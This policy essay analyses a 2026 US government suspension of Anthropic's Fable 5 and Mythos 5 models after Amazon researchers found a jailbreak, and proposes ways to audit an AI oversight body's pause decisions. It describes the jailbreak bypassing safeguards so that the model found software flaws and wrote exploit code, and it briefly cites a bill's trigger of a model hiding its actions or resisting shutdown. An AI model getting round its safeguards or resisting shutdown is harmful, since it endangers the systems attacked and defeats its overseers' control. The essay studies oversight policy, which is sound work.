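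A source close to Anthropic said government officials had heard about the release several times beforehand and had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

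Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also stressed that the hacking skills of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called officials that evening or the next morning.

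Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A user's script recorded that Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

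### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

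Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" but did not say how many had used it in those four days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically could lose service even if all their staff were American.

Officials gave two reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. In conversation, officials cited the jailbreak, for which Anthropic says they offered only verbal evidence.

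The jailbreak could be a reason to suspend Fable 5, which relied on its safeguards to be suitable for public use. It hardly explains the order against Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards. Fear of foreign spying better explains that order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to the earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the cause.

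### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick let a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

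According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company says researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had treated as a national security threat.

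### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI started a limited preview the next day, "at their request", according to its blog post quoted by Fortune (2026). The company said this was not how it preferred to release models.

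CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions. In early July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since Trump's June 2 order had created only a voluntary review. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models after a disagreement with the same administration, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Nobody outside those talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

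### The suspension against each design choice

Developers could not have worked out from the government's statements whether they needed its approval to release a model by default. Trump's June 2 order left them free to release models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a license. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, but in July the White House said that release decisions rested entirely with companies.

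The discovery of a narrow jailbreak, which triggered the suspension, was weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous. Nobody had published a standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrow ones, as they do with every model. Someone was therefore likely to find one whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so the order did not deny Chinese intelligence the ability to do this task. These tests are good evidence of what Amazon obtained from Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have obtained with the same jailbreak. A published standard would have helped by specifying which jailbreaks count, because Fable 5 would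 have passed a rule against known universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of dangerous abilities, while no current model would pass a rule against all jailbreaks.

The order divided users by nationality, which has little to do with whether they will misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. A better order would have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it fixed the fault. Anthropic could already do this, because it sends requests that its classifiers block to Claude Opus 4.8.

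The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Whether one was required is debatable, because the section of the Export Control Reform Act that Lutnick cited sets up an interagency process for identifying the technologies it covers.

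The ninety-minute deadline left enough time to switch off a model but not to retrain and test a classifier. The order also had no end date, so it was formally a ban, although it lasted 18 days.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic would have had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, and it might well have won. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

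The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic has complained. That risk would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on all foreigners. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department lifted the order a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

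Officials demanded a fix, but there is no public sign that they specified what test it had to pass for the suspension to end. Anthropic eventually promised a better classifier, early access to future models, and computing power for government research. The last two may be worthwhile, but they go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Loesel's warning about companies that depend on official approval applies here, because Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were offline.

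### The critics and the best defence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than open licensing, under which officials would have to publish reasons and allow appeals. It also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before the launch, but it does show that cooperating did not protect the company from a suspension.

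Sexton, whose Third Way memo argues for mandatory vetting, is more concerned about unequal treatment. The officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and Sexton doubts they would have treated OpenAI the same way over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Earlier in 2026, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. That history is a reason for suspicion but does not prove a motive. An official told Axios that other models fell below the level of Mythos. The later request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 suggests that capability did matter, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

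Cato and Sexton disagree about mandatory vetting, but both want Congress to replace improvised decisions with a statute. Anthropic wants this too, and said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

The best defence of the officials is that they had a specific security warning and no better tool. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, criminals could have started attacking banks within hours. Officials say they tried persuasion first, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could also restore it quickly if the warning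 proved false.

This is a fair defence of acting quickly, and perhaps of a hold of a few days while CAISI tested the bypass, but it doesn't excuse the rest of the order. Even with a tool made for another purpose, Lutnick could have set an end date, named the fault and said what would count as fixing it.

The public record does not show whether even a short hold was justified. Amazon's report has not been published, and CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's account of it. Officials may have had classified evidence that foreign spies were using the models. It is also unclear whether anyone used the bypass in a real attack, or how much the dispute with the Pentagon influenced the decision.

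### The same facts under the two bills

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both date from July, after the suspension had ended, and neither was law in early December. The table assumes that each was in force and that an order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have issued the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
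| What the Secretary had to determine | That the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk | That a covered incident had already occurred |
| Anthropic's deadline to object | June 22, for a hearing | 5:21 p.m. on June 14, for reconsideration |
| Latest date for an answer | July 22 | June 19 |
| Access to a court | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Immediately, until August 11 |
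| End of the order | July 27, unless a final order replaced it | No date |
| Lawful on the public evidence | Doubtful for a provisional order, probably not for a final one | Almost certainly not |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed grounds to believe that the bypass gave attackers help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available, and that this help created an imminent risk of harm above the bill's threshold. A few minor flaws that other models can also find fall far short of that standard. Commerce could have argued that the real danger was the underlying model's other abilities if the safeguards failed, but it would have needed evidence that the bypass gave access to those abilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

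The bill sets no minimum notice period for a provisional order, so Lutnick might have claimed that 90 minutes was enough. Such an order could have kept Fable 5 offline until late July, even on weak evidence. On the first day, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and conditions for ending it, and Congress would have had a copy by June 15. Even if the company had requested a hearing on June 13, a decision would not have been due until July 13, almost two weeks after the actual suspension ended. The company's fastest way to end the order would have been to finish the classifier and apply for rescission, and Lutnick would have had to decide on the application within 14 days.

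On the public evidence, a judge would probably have called a final order arbitrary, although classified evidence could have changed that.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed an order. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the model, and the U.S. House text excludes structured testing. The model was also following a user's instructions, not hiding its actions or resisting shutdown. If criminals had used the same bypass to cause $100 million in damage, the Secretary could probably have acted, but only after the attack. The bill also would not have prevented what Commerce did, because it leaves officials free to use other laws.

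### Would the exclusivity clause have blocked the letter?

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, only section 8, the act's emergency section, or another statute that expressly refers to it could authorize restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

Whether this would have stopped the June 12 letter depends on why officials sent it. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, and a foreign army can benefit from a model even if no catastrophe is imminent. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to prove that officials acted in substantial part because they thought Fable 5 was about to contribute to a catastrophe. It could have pointed to the role of Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the threat to the financial system. But after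 insisting for days that its model was safe, Anthropic would then have been arguing that the government considered the model catastrophically dangerous, and the government would have denied thinking so.

The clause therefore gives officials a reason to understate a danger. They must follow section 8's deadlines and evidence rules if they call it catastrophic, but they can try export law again if they call it an ordinary national security concern. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that restricts a model because of what it can do or how well its safeguards work. Commerce could keep its usual authority over exports of the weights themselves.

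The clause is harder to apply to the White House's request to OpenAI. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request if officials made it because they feared an imminent catastrophe. But OpenAI was already free to refuse, so declaring the request unenforceable would have changed little. Only the developer can sue under the clause, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release is unlikely to do so.

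## Checking whether the body errs, and in which direction

Months after Claude Fable 5 was suspended, nobody outside the government could tell whether the suspension had prevented anything. A body that regularly pauses models will face the same question about its whole record. Nobody will see the disasters it prevents, and when a laboratory drops a safe project because it expects a long review, the only evidence may be a few emails.

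The body can recover some of this missing evidence by running tests that it doesn't need for any decision. When a pause ends, testers should still finish examining the model to learn whether the danger was real. Outside testers should also re-examine a random sample of the models the body allowed. Otherwise the body will re-examine only models that have already caused trouble, and will learn nothing about dangerous ones that happened to do no harm.

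### Six measures of a body's record

| Measure | What a bad result may mean | How it can mislead | How officials could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Too strict if the model is waiting, too lax if it is already on sale | A year with more hard cases looks worse | Reject applications as incomplete, which restarts the clock |
| Share of pauses that end with a fix or new evidence | Pauses that only postpone a release | The fix may repair something harmless | Call any change to the model a fix |
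| Share of appeals that developers win | Too strict, or careless about reasons | Many developers can't afford to appeal, and nobody can appeal a decision to allow a release | Lift the order just before the judge rules |
| Serious harm from models the body passed | Too lax | Rare disasters may take years to happen | Define harm narrowly, or don't look for it |
| Projects withdrawn before review | Too strict | Some of the projects may have been dangerous | Phone developers and suggest that they withdraw |
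| Extra delay for new kinds of product | Mistaking novelty for danger | New products may need more tests | Label new products as familiar |

Some of these tricks are easy to prevent. The body can start the clock at the first submission and publish decision times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. Appeals are harder to interpret, because an order that officials lift before a ruling, as they did with Fable 5, never counts as a defeat.

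Developers will probably be franker about why they withdrew if someone outside the oversight body asks them. Projects that developers never submit are even harder to count. One clue would be a cluster of models trained with slightly less computing power than the law's threshold, though developers may also stop there to save money.

### Does a new kind of product wait longer?

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared review times for the first high-risk medical device of each kind with those for later ones. The data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first devices spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months instead of 21.

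Stern found that technical novelty had little to do with the wait, and that uncertainty about procedure mattered much more. In an earlier version of the paper, Stern (2014) reported that approval times for later devices fell by about 40% once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published what an application should contain and how it would evaluate one. An AI oversight body that finds a similar gap should therefore, before hiring more experts, check whether it has told developers what to submit.

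Stern estimates that the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. These firms may have been letting richer companies go first, although richer companies may just invent more new kinds of device.

The data include only devices that the agency eventually approved, so they can't be used to count how many pioneers gave up. They also don't show that the extra months were wasted, since reviewers may have used some of them to find faults. Earlier studies of drugs found the opposite pattern, with the first drug of a kind getting through review faster, so an AI body would have to measure the gap in its own review times.

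### What faster approval did

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and three other economists (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs from that period that were later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

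On these figures, the earlier, slower system was too strict. The benefit figure is less certain than the harm figure, because the economists converted estimated economic gains into years of life rather than counting patients. The harm figure also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with undiscovered problems, an important gap given Carpenter's findings about deadlines.

The evidence on cause and effect is better for devices. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types the FDA moved to a lighter class of regulation with similar types it left alone, before and after each change. When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class, which generally requires clinical evidence, to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the agency rose by 140% to 315%. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly.

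When medical devices moved from the middle regulatory class to the lightest, adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this to manufacturers losing a legal defense that came with following the stricter rules, which gave them more to fear from lawsuits. The drop was concentrated among larger firms, which can't easily escape a big judgment through bankruptcy.

These were all established kinds of device. Rogers warns that easing review while people are still discovering how a device fails can increase the risk, and frontier models are closer to that stage than contact lenses are. Slower review can also be worth the delay. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated that American testing requirements for devices were about right, and that the European Union could increase total benefits by 20% by requiring more testing before sale.

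### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that Americans stop using the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine while the agencies investigated a rare side effect. This was formally advice, not an order. Of the more than 6.8 million people who had received the vaccine, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain with low platelet counts, according to the *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021).

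The pause lasted ten days. By the end, officials had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Thirteen of the 15 were women under 50, who had 7 cases per million doses, compared with 0.9 for older women. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) put the total at 17 a few days later.

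An advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a new warning, and the four dissenters wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger women. The committee had seen a model projecting that, over the next six months, resuming vaccination at half its earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid deaths and cause about 26 cases of clotting. For women under 50, the benefit was much closer to the risk, with six deaths prevented and seven clotting cases per million doses.

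At the earlier pace implied by the model, Americans would have received about a million more doses during the ten-day pause, and those doses would have caused only two to four clotting cases. The pause helped mainly by informing younger women, who could then choose a different vaccine, and doctors, who learned not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots.

Studies disagree about whether the Johnson & Johnson pause put people off vaccination. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford honors thesis, estimated that it cut first doses of all vaccines by 1.2 million a week, so that by mid-June 11 million fewer people had been vaccinated and as many as 500 more may have died of Covid. But these figures depend on an estimate of how vaccination would have gone without the pause, at a time when the country was running out of people eager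 to be vaccinated. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) attributed the slowdown to that shortage and found no evidence that the pause changed people's intentions.

Two other survey studies also found little damage. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, used Census Bureau surveys and found no significant change in the share of adults who were hesitant, although already hesitant people became more worried about safety. Their data ended only three days after the pause. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, used answers from 56,193 unvaccinated people over a longer period. The hesitant share was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then leveled off.

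We would expect a different pattern if the pause had scared off millions of people, so Kohler's estimate is probably too high. But surveys measure what people intend to do, and these could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The verdict on the vaccine also changed over time. When the pause began, officials knew of about 0.9 cases per million doses. By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, or 3.23 cases per million doses. That May, it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. A reviewer might have called the pause an overreaction in May 2021 but thought a year later that it had ended too soon. An oversight body should date each verdict on its past decisions and revisit the important ones.

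### Blind reviews and rehearsals

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases that had gone wrong. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

Outside experts could review a body's old cases without learning what happened next, so that hindsight doesn't affect their judgment. They would see only the evidence available when the body decided, with the developer's name and the original decision removed, and would say whether they would have ordered a pause. The cases should include models that the body allowed. If the reviewers would have paused many of those, the body may be too lax.

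Blind review has two weaknesses here. There are so few frontier models that an expert may recognize one from its test scores, and reviewers trained like the original officials may repeat their mistakes. The organizers should therefore slip in some invented cases with known answers.

Rehearsals test how the body's officials act under pressure, unlike the drills described earlier, which would test whether a developer's switches work. A private assessor might send a realistic warning on a Friday evening, and auditors would measure how long officials took to read it, question the developer and draft a narrow order. Some rehearsals should involve a false alarm, or officials will learn that the correct answer is always to pause.

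Airport security is a good precedent for covert testing, because real attacks are too rare to show how well screeners find weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Such tests are useful only if nobody warns the staff, so an outside auditor should choose the date.

### Reasons, reports and an expiry date

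Four days after the vaccine pause ended, the CDC published its case counts, the committee's vote, the dissenters' objections and its modeling results, so outsiders could check the decision. Its early messages were less clear. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed unvaccinated adults about the wording. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, after reading about "a small number of reports" of clots, 58% guessed that there had been at least 100 cases, but there had been six. An order to pause a model should give the number of failed tests and the number of attempts.

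The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would require the Secretary of Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and to justify anything removed from them. But the U.S. House text would not require the Secretary to publish refusals to lift an order. Publishing those refusals would help outsiders notice if officials kept changing what they wanted from a developer.

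Congress would learn within seven days how each order ended. The Secretary's twice-yearly report would cover every order, the result of each hearing and court case, and any changes to the test methods. The report would not have to cover warnings that led to no order, so Congress should require it to list every referral from a private assessor.

The bill's emergency section also sets no expiry date for the power itself. The same sponsors included one in their June draft, which would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. An expiry date makes legislators vote again to keep a power once they have seen how officials use it. Congress let the independent counsel law, which provided special prosecutors to investigate senior officials, expire in 1999 after members of both parties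 came to dislike it.

A useful power can also expire by accident. In July 2023, a federal program that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because a senator blocked a quick vote, although the House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. A five-year term would be reasonable for a pause power, with an independent audit due a year before the term ends. If Congress had not voted by the end of the term, the power could continue once for six months. Orders already in force should run to their own end dates, so that a developer can't escape one by waiting for the law to expire.

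### A scorecard for 12 pauses

In a hypothetical example, an oversight body reviewed 200 releases over four years and paused 12. Outside testers later examined the paused models where they could, along with a random sample of 40 of the 188 models the body had passed.

| | Familiar kinds | New kinds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Releases reviewed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Median days to a decision | 20 | 34 | 22 |
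| Pauses | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Pauses where tests confirmed the danger and the developer fixed it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Pauses where tests found the model safe enough | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pauses where nobody found out | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Passed models that caused serious harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed models re-tested | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| Dangerous models among those re-tested | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Projects withdrawn before review | 5 | 9 | 14 |

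In the four unresolved cases, a judge set aside one order because its reasons were inadequate, one developer abandoned its model, and two orders lapsed before testers finished.

The body paused 6% of releases, but we can't tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing how many releases were dangerous. Of the 12 paused models, between five and nine were dangerous, depending on the unresolved cases. That is a fairly good hit rate when most models are safe, but it doesn't show that the body's cutoff was right, because ten of the pauses may have been obvious and the other two little more than guesses.

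To check the cutoff, reviewers need to look at the models that officials only just decided to pause and those they only just allowed. They could do this much better if officials had written down a probability of danger at each decision. Of the models given about a 10% chance of being dangerous, roughly one in ten should turn out to be so.

No serious harm has been recorded from the 188 releases, but the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.6% per release, at the 95% confidence level. If only one dangerous model in ten causes visible harm within four years, as many as 30 of the 188 could be dangerous.

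The random re-tests are more informative. They found one dangerous model in 40, which suggests about five among the 188, although the true number could be anywhere from one to about 22, even if the tests make no mistakes.

In the earlier invented example, pausing a dangerous model averted 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe one caused. At that ratio, a single missed danger outweighs all of the body's wrongful pauses, which numbered at most seven. But a stricter cutoff would also have stopped more safe models, so the body was too lax only if it could have caught the missed model by pausing fewer than 20 extra safe ones. Blind reviewers could estimate how many extra pauses this would have taken by counting the passed models that had looked at least as worrying as the missed one.

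The columns for familiar and new kinds suggest a different problem, which is that the body may be too quick to pause new kinds of model. It paused 15% of new kinds but under 4% of familiar ones. Among the paused models known to be either dangerous or safe, all four familiar models were dangerous, but only one of the four new ones was. If novelty made no difference, chance would produce a split this unfavorable to new models about 7% of the time, so the split is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the body is too quick to pause them.

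Other measures suggest the same pattern. New kinds of model waited 70% longer for a decision than familiar ones, about twice the gap Stern found for devices. They also made up most of the withdrawals, despite being a fifth of the reviews. The body may therefore be too strict with new kinds of model and too lax with familiar ones. Moving the cutoff for every model would make one of those problems worse. Clearer guidance for developers of new kinds of model and harder tests for familiar models could reduce both.
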